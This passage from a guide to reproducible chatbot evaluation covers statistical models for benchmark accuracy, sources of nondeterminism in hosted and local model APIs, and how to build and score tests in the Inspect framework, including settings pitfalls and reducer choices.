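How much repetition helps also depends on whether the claim is about the questions tested or about questions like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call accuracy on the tested questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on questions like them "generalised accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3).

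For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so only the within-item variance matters. In the example, the standard error is 1.1 points with one run and 0.5 with five. For generalised accuracy, the standard errors are larger, at 2.1 and 1.9 points, because another set of questions might be easier or harder. Five runs therefore make the result for these 200 questions much more precise but add little precision to a claim about a chatbot's general knowledge.

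NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, states that the ordinary standard error makes intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide, and that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model, a method that estimates several sources of variation together. A simple version for comparing two conditions is:

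log-odds of a right answer = overall level + effect of the condition + easiness of the item

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale that keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. The model is called "mixed" because it combines a fixed effect for the condition, which the tester wants to measure, with random effects for the items, which are assumed to follow a bell curve. Adding a term that lets the condition's effect vary between items removes the assumption that a change in wording affects every question equally.

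Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 AI models' answers to three benchmarks. According to NIST, a well-specified mixed model and simple averaging gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but the mixed model's confidence intervals were narrower.

The model can also show how benchmarks with similar scores differ. The AI models averaged about 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about simple tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", a set of logic questions. Results on the penguin questions varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions, so repeats would improve the overall estimate more for the logic questions.

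The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as that item difficulty follows a bell curve. This may be a poor fit if a chatbot always gets most items right and always gets a few wrong. Mixed models offer some ways to check the fit, but for a small comparison with complete data, the item-by-item differences are easier to calculate and easier for others to verify.

Whether an analysis treats benchmarks as fixed can matter more than which method it uses. Wang and colleagues' mixed model, which allowed the gap between the API and the chat interfaces to vary by benchmark, put the average gap at 3.4 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Their bootstrap, which repeatedly drew new samples from the items already collected but kept the nine benchmarks fixed, put it at 3.2 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 3.6. The narrower interval is suitable for a claim about those nine benchmarks,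 but a claim that API scores are generally higher needs the wider one. Even the wider interval is only a rough guide, because the researchers did not pick the benchmarks at random.

### Correcting for many tests

At the usual 5% threshold, a comparison with no real difference will look significant one time in 20. Wang and colleagues tested 63 combinations of system and benchmark. If the access route had never made a difference, they would have expected about three significant results by chance.

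They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 5% multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tests. It then accepts every result up to and including the last one whose p-value is at or below that threshold.

Without correction, 43 of the 63 gaps had p-values below 0.05. The largest of these p-values was 0.0355, for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking on MMLU. The limit for the 43rd-smallest p-value is 0.05 × 43/63, or 0.0341, so this result dropped out and 42 remained. The Bonferroni correction, a stricter method, keeps only gaps with p-values below 0.05/63 and would have kept 26. It suits a study where even one false positive would be a serious problem.

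A correction covers only the tests researchers include in it. Encarnación and colleagues corrected their main tests but treated separate analyses of each benchmark as exploratory. Their finding that ChatGPT was less accurate than the API on SafetyBench with search off has an uncorrected p-value of 0.025. This result is a good reason to run another test but fairly weak evidence by itself. Choosing the main comparison before collecting any answers helps readers tell planned tests from exploratory ones.

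### What repetition cannot fix

More runs reduce random error, but they don't remove a bias that every run shares. If the answer key is wrong, the chatbot loses the point each time it answers correctly. A leading question or a faulty scoring rule can also distort every run in the same direction. In these cases, adding runs narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

Errors in the answer key can especially distort measures of reliability. The Princeton researchers used a set of customer service tasks called τ-bench to test whether AI agents could tell which tasks they would get right. When the key was wrong, an agent that was confident in a correct answer looked overconfident. After the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors, almost every agent scored better on this test. A tester should therefore check by hand any item that is marked wrong in every run of a chatbot.

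Repeating runs can't separate drift from the effect of a condition either, so the tester still needs to alternate the conditions. If an update lowered accuracy by two points between five polite runs and five blunt ones, the drop would be nearly three standard errors, and more runs before and after the update would make the false result look more convincing.

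## What fixed API settings control and what still varies

Hosted models often return different text when a tester sends the same question twice, even if both API requests name the same dated snapshot and set the temperature to zero. Scores usually vary less than wording.

| Setting | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot | The trained model, according to the provider | The software and hardware that run it | Providers retire snapshots |
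| System prompt | The tester's instructions | Any text the provider adds | It can't recreate a chat product |
| Temperature | How random the choice of each token is | Small changes in the probabilities | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 don't accept a custom value |
| Top-p and top-k | How many of the likeliest tokens are eligible | Which eligible token comes next | They add nothing at temperature zero |
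| Seed | The sequence of random draws | The probabilities that the draws apply to | Some APIs don't offer one |
| Reasoning effort | Roughly how much the model reasons | The length and content of the reasoning | Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash can't turn reasoning off |
| Output limit | The maximum number of tokens | The actual length | Hidden reasoning may use up the limit |
| Tools | Which tools the model can use | Whether it uses them and what they return | Some services search by default |

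### Snapshots and system prompts

A snapshot should keep the trained model fixed, but the provider can still change how it runs. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, retested one snapshot after a year. Facchini asked models whether to invest in a startup, and how much, varying only the founder's name, gender and university. OpenAI's "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" answered the same 5,400 requests in September 2025 and September 2026. Both times it offered more money to founders from elite universities, but the premium in 2026 was about four-fifths of its 2025 size.

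The prompt files from the two dates are identical, so a change in wording can't explain the difference. The cause is uncertain, partly because Facchini's software did not save the model name in each response in 2025. Facchini's interpretation is that OpenAI changed how it ran the model, but he does not present this as established.

Saving the model name that the API returns helps only if it identifies a specific version. In *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, Rover, Siqueira and colleagues requested "gpt-4", and OpenAI's response named the dated version "gpt-4-0613". But in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), requests for "mistral-large-latest" returned the same alias, so the researchers could not tell which version had answered.

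A tester can also fix the system prompt, or leave it out as Facchini did. This makes the tester's part of the input repeatable, though an outsider can't check whether the provider adds anything. Fixing the system prompt doesn't make the API behave like the chat product, as the experiments with circulating prompts showed.

### Temperature, top-p and seeds

Providers don't always disclose their default temperature. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* used six services without setting any sampling options and recorded all six defaults as unknown.

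Models that don't accept a temperature setting cause a similar problem. Facchini used a temperature of 0.7 where possible but could not set one for Claude Fable 5.1. Testers can't turn off random sampling in such a model, so they have to measure its effect by repeating the test.

Top-k and top-p limit which tokens the software can pick. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. If options A, B and C have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, a top-p of 0.8 removes C and raises the other two to 55.6% and 44.4%. At temperature zero, the software picks the most likely token anyway. This fits the results in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024), where top-p had little effect on whether outputs repeated.

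A seed is the starting number for a random number generator. The same seed produces the same draws, but these lead to the same tokens only if the probabilities are also the same. Suppose token A has a probability of 50%, and the software picks it for any draw below 0.5 and token B otherwise. If a rounding difference lowers A's probability to 49.9%, the software picks B instead of A for a draw of 0.4995.

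At temperature zero there are no random draws, so the seed has no effect. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) lists a different seed for each of its three runs at temperature zero, but only to label the runs.

At higher temperatures, a seed helps reproduce outputs only if the service uses it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), researchers repeated three requests to a hosted model at a temperature of 1, with the same seed each time. None of the four pairs of outputs they could compare matched, while a server they controlled reproduced all 34 of its outputs. The hosted service may have silently ignored the seed, and four pairs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

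Some APIs don't accept a seed. Rover and colleagues could not send one to Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic's API did not support it. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports the same limitation for the APIs used in the study to reach models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2.

### Reasoning, output length and tools

Facchini turned reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and set it to "low" for Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash had no option to turn it off. Reasoning therefore can't be held constant across these models, and a gap in results between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol could partly reflect Gemini's extra reasoning.

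An output limit cuts off an answer at a set number of tokens without prompting the model to write a shorter one. If the limit is too low, the model may never reach its final answer, and a scoring program could count this as a mistake. Rover and colleagues gave most models 1,024 tokens but gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 8,192, because its hidden reasoning counted towards the limit and left less room for the visible answer. Testers should report how many of each model's answers reach the limit.

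Tools are usually off unless the tester asks for them, but Perplexity's Sonar searches the web by default. Fixing the list of tools doesn't fix what they return, because a web page or database can change between requests. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, recommend recording the tools' outputs and replaying them. This makes the test easier to repeat, but the test then measures how the model uses old search results, not how well it searches now.

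### Why identical requests can differ at temperature zero

Even when the software always picks the token with the highest score, the scores can vary slightly. Computers round the results of calculations to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total.

Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits is choosing between two candidates for the next token. Token B has a score of 9.01. Token A's score is the sum of 9.00 and four terms of 0.004 each.

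| Order of addition | Calculation | Score for A | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large number first | 9.00 + 0.004 = 9.004, which rounds to 9.00 each time | 9.00 | B |
| Small numbers first | 0.004 × 4 = 0.016, then 9.00 + 0.016 = 9.016, which rounds to 9.02 | 9.02 | A |

Three digits is not far from reality. BF16, a common 16-bit number format for language models, keeps between two and three significant digits.

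A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models, divides its work among many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that, contrary to a common assumption, this is not the main reason outputs vary, because the calculations that generate text rarely depend on which core finishes first. It illustrates this with a short program that multiplies the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and gets exactly the same result each time.

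Thinking Machines Lab instead points to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The same batch would produce the same output every time, but an API user can't control how many other people's requests arrive at the same moment.

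An experiment in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) fits this explanation. Researchers ran a Llama model on their own computer and set it to always choose the most likely token. When they processed cases in batches of four, seven of eight outputs differed from those produced one case at a time. When they repeated the test one case at a time, every output matched.

Outsiders can't see the batches inside a commercial service, so the evidence that batch size causes most of the variation there is indirect. Other causes may contribute. *The Deterministic Horizon* attributes some of the small differences between its runs of open models to GPU operations that don't always add numbers in the same order.

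### How one token changes an answer

Rounding matters most when two tokens have similar scores. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models on single GPUs and processed the same prompts alongside different sets of other prompts. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more than those close to 0 or 1. The size of the variation was similar for all four models, which suggests that a model's outputs vary more when more of its token choices are close or its answers are longer.

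In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example of a close choice between two words. In one answer, a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it continued with "know". In another answer to the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers diverged from that point.

Two requests have more chances to diverge when the answer is longer. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 at each token, they will produce the same ten-token answer 99% of the time, but the same 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time. Reasoning models are especially likely to diverge because they may write thousands of tokens before answering.

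Someone who controls the server can avoid the batch problem by using software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which Thinking Machines Lab calls batch invariance. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times through vLLM, a popular program for running models. The standard version produced 80 different outputs, and the batch-invariant version produced the same output every time.

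The batch-invariant version is slower because it gives up some optimizations for particular batch sizes, but the forum summary describes the slowdown as "not disastrous". LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presented a similar option for SGLang, another program for running models. These tools help people who run their own models, but API users benefit only if their provider adopts them.

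### Identical text and stable scores

Two outputs can be worded differently but give the same answer, so anyone who calls a model "reproducible" needs to specify whether they mean the text, the answers or the score.

The 2025 version of Atil and colleagues' study, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, measured all of these. The researchers tested five models through APIs on eight multiple-choice tasks, with and without worked examples in the prompt. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and ran every combination ten times. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o with worked examples.

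| Task | Same text in all ten runs | Same option in all ten runs | Right in every run | Right in at least one run | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Funny misspellings of names | 0% | 95.2% | 88.4% | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 89.0% | 74.5% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 88.0% | 69.0% |

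On the directions task, GPT-4o's wording changed on more than half the questions, but it almost always chose the same option. A tester who needs only the score could ignore this variation. In college mathematics, the chosen answers also varied. Of the 100 questions, GPT-4o got 44 right in every run, 12 wrong in every run, and the other 44 right in only some runs.

Atil and colleagues found that accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs. A tester comparing only two runs should expect a smaller gap, because ten runs offer more chances for an unusually high or low score. If scores followed a bell curve, a 15-point range across ten runs would correspond to an average gap of five or six points between two. This is only a rough estimate, because scores did not follow a bell curve in the two cases the researchers checked.

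The study also reports a "best possible" score of 75% and a "worst possible" score of 3% in college mathematics for Mixtral, an open model. The best possible score counts every question the model got right in at least one run, while the worst possible score counts only those it got right in every run. No single run necessarily scored 75% or 3%, although the paper's discussion describes the 72-point gap as a difference between runs.

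These results date from February 2025, and the models tested are now old. The scoring program used fixed rules to find the chosen option, so it may have counted some changes in format as changes in the answer. Answers were fairly consistent in Wang and colleagues' more recent API tests, so current models may be steadier on many multiple-choice questions.

### The preprint with 4,104 experiments

*Same Prompt, Different Answer*, by Rover and colleagues, reports a much lower figure for identical text. According to its abstract, models used through APIs reproduced their outputs only 22.1% of the time at temperature zero, compared with 95.6% for models run on the researchers' own computers. The paper's 4,104 "experiments" are individual outputs, some from tests at higher temperatures.

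The main tasks were to summarise scientific abstracts in three sentences and to extract details from them. The researchers compared the full text exactly, so even one extra comma counted as a failure to reproduce. The 77.9% of cases that failed therefore didn't necessarily involve a change in the models' conclusions. The outputs were nearly equivalent by an automated measure of similarity in meaning, although this kind of measure can miss a small but important change, such as a different number.

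The definition of a match is also unclear. A note in the supplement defines the match rate as the share of abstracts for which all five outputs were identical. But the supplement also gives a match rate of 0.644 for single abstracts, and under this definition the rate for a single abstract can only be 0 or 1.

The researchers probably calculated the share of matching pairs. In the test that produced the 0.644, each abstract had ten outputs, which form 45 pairs. If eight outputs were identical and the other two matched each other, 29 pairs would match, and 29/45 is 0.644. The definition matters because when four of five outputs are identical, 60% of pairs match, but the stricter definition gives zero.

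The average also combines different services. DeepSeek Chat had a match rate of 80% on the extraction task, even though the researchers did not send it a seed. Perplexity's Sonar matched only 1% to 10% of the time, but it searched the web, so the model's input may have changed between requests.

Some of the data are also inconsistent. The supplement reports a 44.3% match rate for GPT-4 on extraction with a fixed seed, but its table of completed tests lists no tests for that combination. There is good evidence that the hosted models reproduced their text less often than the local ones, but the 22.1% figure is not a reliable estimate for APIs in general.

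The gap between APIs and local computers may also partly reflect differences between the models. The local ones were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), while most of the API models were commercial products such as GPT-4 and Claude. To separate the effect of the model from that of the serving system, Rover and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B through a hosting company. They conclude that complex serving systems cause the gap, but a test of one small model on one host is limited evidence for that.

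*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports much less variation in a test that asked each of 500 questions about pieces of text 50 times at temperature zero. About 1% to 7% of outputs differed from the most common wording, and a language model judged the answers equivalent more than 99% of the time. How much the text varies depends on the model, the host and the task, so testers should measure it on their own questions.

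### Number formats and hardware

Even someone who runs a model locally may get different results on different equipment. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They tested each configuration with two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, and with the more precise 32-bit FP32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points.

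| Model and mathematics test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The DeepSeek model reasons at length before answering, and its results varied more than those of Qwen2.5, which doesn't. Its answers to AIME'24 questions also varied widely in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16.

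Much of the 9.15-point figure comes from the size of the test. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, compared with 500 in MATH500, so each AIME question is worth 3.3 points. If each answer had an independent 50% chance of being right, the standard deviation of the score would be about 9.1 points. The 9.15 is also a rough estimate because it comes from only 12 configurations. It shows that hardware can seriously affect scores on a small test, but it doesn't show that accuracy usually varies this much.

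FP32 made the results almost identical across configurations, but storing a model in FP32 takes twice as much memory as in a 16-bit format. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues developed a method that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. They recommend FP32 for a single run at temperature zero. For testers with enough computing power, they recommend using random sampling, repeating the test and reporting the average with error bars.

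API users normally can't choose the number format. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) points out that companies hosting open models may offer the same model in several formats under one name. The study kept the hosting company and format fixed throughout, so that a change in either could not be mistaken for an effect of the experiment.

### When a snapshot disappears

A second tester can't rerun a test if the provider has withdrawn the snapshot. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only OpenAI's was still available through the same route a year later. Google also replaced one of the newer models during the study.

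| Model | Released | What happened | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2411 | November 2024 | Retired on May 31, 2026 | About 18 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 5, 2025 | Shut down on June 1, 2026 | About 16 months |
| DeepSeek V3.1 on Together AI | August 21, 2025 | Withdrawn from the shared service on May 14, 2026 | About 9 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | Requests redirected to Gemini 3.8 Flash from October 8, 2026 | 8 weeks |

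A redirect can be worse for a tester than a shutdown, because a request to a retired model normally fails and so reveals the problem. A request for Gemini 3.7 Flash after October 8 would still have received an answer, but from a different model. A tester who had read neither the notice nor the returned model name could have reported that the original result failed to reproduce.

Providers often give little warning. Facchini reviewed documents from six companies and found notice periods of zero to six months. Companies missed both of the notice periods that Facchini could check. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* also reports the loss of its original API access to six models.

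Before starting, a tester should therefore look up the shutdown date and leave enough time for reruns.

### Models with downloadable weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), a tester can keep a copy that no provider can change or retire. For example, DeepSeek has published the weights of V3.1, so people with enough computing power can still run it after its withdrawal from Together AI's shared service.

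Running a model locally also makes identical text a realistic goal. Atil and colleagues got the same results every time when they ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the usual techniques for faster serving. In Rover and colleagues' tests of local models, the first output after a model started sometimes differed from the rest. A tester can deal with this by sending a practice request before each run and discarding the output.

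To repeat a run exactly, the second tester needs the same weights, software, number format and batch size, and preferably the same type of GPU. Even a careful local study can leave out some of this information. The records for *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, for example, lack the driver versions and complete fingerprints of the weight files.

Cost limits which models people can run locally. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* ran models with up to 9 billion parameters on a single GPU with 24 GB of memory, but used hosting companies for the larger open models. The weights of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are not public, so nobody outside the companies and their partners can test those models locally. Researchers can learn little about how ChatGPT behaves from a precise rerun of a small open model.

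A tester studying a commercial model can still make use of an open one by running the same questions through both and publishing the open model's results as a reference. If a second tester reproduces those results but the commercial model's score differs by more than the ordinary variation between runs, the questions and the scoring program are unlikely to be the cause. The commercial model or the way the provider runs it has probably changed.

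## Building the test in Inspect

Inspect is open-source Python software for evaluating language models. A tester describes a test in a short file, and Inspect sends the questions to a model, scores the answers and saves an evaluation log. *Inspect*, the home page of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation, dates the software to May 2024, when the organisation was called the AI Safety Institute.

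Allaire (2024), who led Inspect's development, described it in *Case Study* as shared infrastructure for researchers, governments and AI companies. Allaire argued that open code would let independent researchers check the institute's methods. Anyone who doubts a score can also read the code that produced it. The MIT licence lets people use and change that code for free.

The UK AI Security Institute now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs. Inspect's *Changelog* (2026) lists version 0.3.287, from October 31, 2026, as the newest. The package record for an earlier version, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), is dated September 26 and classes the software as "beta". The version number rose by 16 in those five weeks, so a second tester needs the write-up to state the exact version.

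### The parts of a test

Inspect calls an item a "sample" and each repeat an "epoch". Its other parts correspond roughly to the steps of a test by hand.

| Part | What it does | Equivalent in a test by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Holds the questions and the right answers or marking rules | The question list and answer key |
| Solver | Carries out the steps that obtain an answer | Opening a new chat and typing the question |
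| Scorer | Marks each answer | Reading and marking |
| Task | Combines the dataset, solver and scorer | The written procedure |
| Model provider | Connects Inspect to an API or a local model | The chatbot's website |
| Generation settings | Set options such as the output limit and reasoning effort | The few options in the menu |
| Epochs | Repeat every item | Asking all the questions again |
| Tools and sandbox | Let the model search or run programs | The product's own tools |

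The simplest solver, `generate()`, sends the question and collects the reply. Other solvers can add a system prompt, ask the model to criticise its own answer, or hold a longer conversation. A tester can swap the solver without editing the questions or the scoring, which makes it easy to test one change at a time.

Some tests need the model to do more than write text. A test of programming skill might give the model a tool for running commands, and those commands could damage the tester's computer. Inspect can run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment built with software such as Docker. A test of factual questions needs neither tools nor a sandbox.

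### From a chat window to a task file

Suppose a tester has typed 200 nutrition questions into ChatGPT, each in a new chat, and marked the answers by hand. The tester now wants to compare two models on the same questions, with five repeats. The first step is to save the questions in a spreadsheet file, `nutrition.csv`, which begins like this:

```
id,question,criterion
1,Which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy?,The answer should name vitamin C or ascorbic acid
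2,Which mineral does the thyroid need to make its hormones?,The answer should name iodine
```

The third column takes some thought because the tester has to write down the rule for accepting answers. Someone marking by hand might accept "ascorbic acid" without noticing that this was a decision.

The task file, `nutrition.py`, follows a pattern in the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading*:

```python
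from inspect_ai import Task, task
from inspect_ai.model import ModelRole
from inspect_ai.solver import generate
from inspect_ai.scorer import model_graded_qa
from inspect_ai.dataset import FieldSpec, csv_dataset

@task
def nutrition():
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset(
            "nutrition.csv",
            sample_fields=FieldSpec(
                id="id", input="question", target="criterion"
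            ),
        ),
        solver=generate(),
        scorer=model_graded_qa(
            model_role=ModelRole("grader", required=True)
        ),
    )
```

The tester then installs the software, gives it an API key for each of the three companies involved, and runs the test:

```
pip install inspect-ai==0.3.287 openai anthropic google-genai

inspect eval nutrition.py \
  --model openai/gpt-6-luna,anthropic/claude-haiku-5-5 \
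  --model-role 'grader={model: google/gemini-3.6-flash, temperature: 0}' \
  --epochs 5 --epochs-reducer mean \
  --reasoning-effort none \
  --max-tokens 2048
```

| Line | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `csv_dataset(...)` | The wording and marking rule of each question | Whether the questions suit the claim |
| `solver=generate()` | One separate request per answer, with no added instructions, tools or earlier messages | Anything the provider adds |
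| `scorer=model_graded_qa(...)` | A second model marks the answers, and the test fails if the tester names no grader | Whether the grader marks correctly |
| `inspect-ai==0.3.287` | The version of Inspect | The versions of the other packages |
| `--model` | The two models under test | Whether "gpt-6-luna", which has no date, is an alias |
| `--model-role` | The same grader for both models, at temperature zero | Small variations in its grades |
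| `--epochs 5 --epochs-reducer mean` | Five answers per question, which Inspect averages | Drift, because all five come from the same session |
| `--reasoning-effort none` | No reasoning before the answer, for either model | Whether ChatGPT uses the same setting |
| `--max-tokens 2048` | The output limit | How many answers reach it |

The command sets no temperature for the two models under test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Using Models*, OpenAI's reasoning models accept a temperature only when reasoning is off, and Anthropic's current models never accept one. Inspect drops the setting with a warning when a model rejects it. Adding `--temperature 0` would therefore change the temperature for GPT-6 Luna and leave Claude Haiku 5.5 at its default, although the comparison should treat them alike.

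Before the full test, the tester can run the command with `--limit 5` and one epoch. This produces ten answers, few enough to read in full along with their grades.

The full test produces 2,000 answers. Collecting them by hand would take about 67 hours at two minutes each. Inspect sends up to ten requests at a time by default, so it can collect them in about 17 minutes if each answer takes five seconds. It also opens the separate conversations, labels the answers and applies the same marking procedure to each one.

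### The decisions that remain

Inspect does not check whether a question is well written. Suppose one item asks how much vitamin C an adult needs each day, and the criterion is the UK recommendation of 40 milligrams. The US recommendation is 90 milligrams for men and 75 for women. A model that gives the US figures in all five runs will lose the point each time, and the result will look like a consistent gap in its knowledge. The tester has to notice the problem and either specify a country in the question or accept either country's figures.

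The UK AI Security Institute writes in a guide to its question-and-answer tests that their quality "hinges on the questions". The answers typically run from 100 to 400 words, and software can do most of the grading. The institute would still combine these tests with other methods, such as longer tasks, for a full assessment of what a system can do.

The tester also has to make choices about scoring. If a model replies to a question by asking for the user's age, `generate()` stops there and the grader will probably mark the reply wrong. That is reasonable for a test of factual recall, but in a test of medical advice, asking first might be the best response. The tester would then need a different criterion or a solver that answers the model's question.

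The Inspect version tests two models with no system prompt rather than ChatGPT, so claims about ChatGPT still need to be supported by answers from the chat interface.

### How Inspect combines repeated runs

With five epochs, each question has five scores, which Inspect combines into one using a "reducer". The default reducer takes the mean, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* describes several others, and the choice can change the result substantially.

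Suppose a model answers the same 200 items in each of five runs. It gets 140 right in all five runs, 20 in four, 20 in two, and 20 in none. The table shows the score under each rule.

| Reducer | What it gives each item | Right in 4 of 5 | Right in 2 of 5 | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mean` | The average | 0.8 | 0.4 | 82% |
| `majority` | The result of more than half the runs | 1 | 0 | 80% |
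| `max` | The best result | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| `pass_at_2` | The chance that at least one of two runs is right | 1 | 0.7 | 87% |
| `pass_k_2` | The chance that both of two runs are right | 0.6 | 0.1 | 77% |
| `at_least_5` | 1 if all five runs are right | 0 | 0 | 70% |

`pass_at_2` and `pass_k_2` come from counting pairs of runs. Five runs form ten pairs. If two runs are right, three pairs contain no right answer, so `pass_at_2`, the chance of at least one right answer, is 7/10. Only one pair contains two right answers, so `pass_k_2`, the chance that both are right, is 1/10.

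The same answers can therefore produce a headline score of 70% or 90%. `max` and `pass_at_2` suit tasks where someone can try several times and recognise a correct result, such as writing a program that has to pass a check. They are a poor choice for nutrition questions, because a user who needs the answer usually can't tell which of two replies is right. The mean gives the accuracy that a user who asks once can expect.

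The UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains that Inspect combines the epochs for each item before it calculates results across items. The standard error is therefore based on 200 questions, not 1,000 answers. If several questions are rewordings of one fact, the tester has to group them with `stderr(cluster=...)`, because Inspect can't detect this from the questions.

Inspect can also print a confidence interval for each model, and the institute suggests checking whether two models' intervals overlap. This is a weak test when both models answer the same items. In the earlier example of polite and blunt wording, the intervals would overlap even though the paired comparison of five runs showed a highly significant drop. A better test is to calculate the difference on each item from the two logs.

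### Settings the tester never typed

Two people can run the same task file with the same command and still use different settings. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks* lists four sources of settings, from lowest to highest priority: values in the task file, changes made with the `task_with()` function, environment variables, and options in the command.

Environment variables are the easiest to miss. Inspect reads them automatically from a file named `.env` in the current folder or, if there isn't one, in a parent folder. Every command option has a matching variable, so a line left over from an old project could add a system prompt to all 200 questions. The settings in the command above, such as the output limit, override these variables, but the command doesn't set a system prompt.

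Inspect also adjusts some settings to fit the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* gives several examples that could mislead a tester who added a third model to the comparison:

- Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, accepts only the maximum level of reasoning, so Inspect submits `--reasoning-effort none` as "max".
- Meta's Muse Spark always reasons, so Inspect ignores "none" and logs a warning.
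- Inspect sets Gemini's adjustable safety filters to "none" unless the tester changes them.

With Kimi K3, the setting does the opposite of what the tester asked, so a table that listed all the models as "reasoning off" would be wrong. Kimi's extra reasoning could also explain a higher score. The Gemini default matters less for nutrition questions, but a study of how often Gemini blocks harmful requests could get a different result with the filters on.

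### Missing scores

By default, Inspect stops the whole test at the first error it can't recover from. In a test with 2,000 answers, a tester may prefer to let it continue, but then some answers will have no score, and how the tester treats them affects the accuracy.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* illustrates this with four items. The model gets one right and one wrong, the scoring software fails on the third, and the grader returns an unreadable grade for the fourth. Inspect leaves out the last two, so it reports an accuracy of 50%. Another setting, `score_on_error`, makes Inspect also score items that fail while the model is still working on them. If the third item had failed that way and its partial answer had scored zero, the accuracy would be 33%.

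When the tested model doesn't follow the required format, pattern-matching scorers mark its answer wrong, whereas when the grader doesn't follow its own format, Inspect leaves the answer unscored. Both rules are sensible, but a grader that tends to fail on long answers would remove them from the results, and the remaining answers might be easier.

Repeating a question can hide missing grades. If a question is run five times, and one answer is graded correct but the other four grades are unreadable, the mean of the available scores is 1 and Inspect counts the question as fully scored. The summary would then show no missing items. A tester should count the unscored answers in each epoch before relying on the average.

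Extra measurements can go wrong in a similar way. When Inspect combines epochs, it averages the main score but keeps only the first epoch's "metadata", the additional information attached to a score. If a tester stored the length of each answer in the metadata and then averaged the lengths, the result would cover only the first of the five runs.

### Answers that the scorer misreads

The nutrition test uses a second model as its grader because the answers are open-ended. Simpler scorers, which compare text, cost nothing and always give the same mark to the same reply, but they can be consistently wrong. The table applies the rules in the UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers* to invented replies.

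| Scorer | Rule | Right answer | Reply | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `includes()` | The right answer appears anywhere | iron | "Copper, which the body absorbs best in an acidic environment" | Right, because "environment" contains "iron" |
| `match()` | The right answer comes at the end, by default | vitamin C | "A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy" | Wrong |
| `answer()` | The right answer follows "ANSWER:" | iodine | "The answer is iodine" | Wrong |
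| `exact()` | The whole reply equals the right answer | vitamin C | "Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C" | Wrong |

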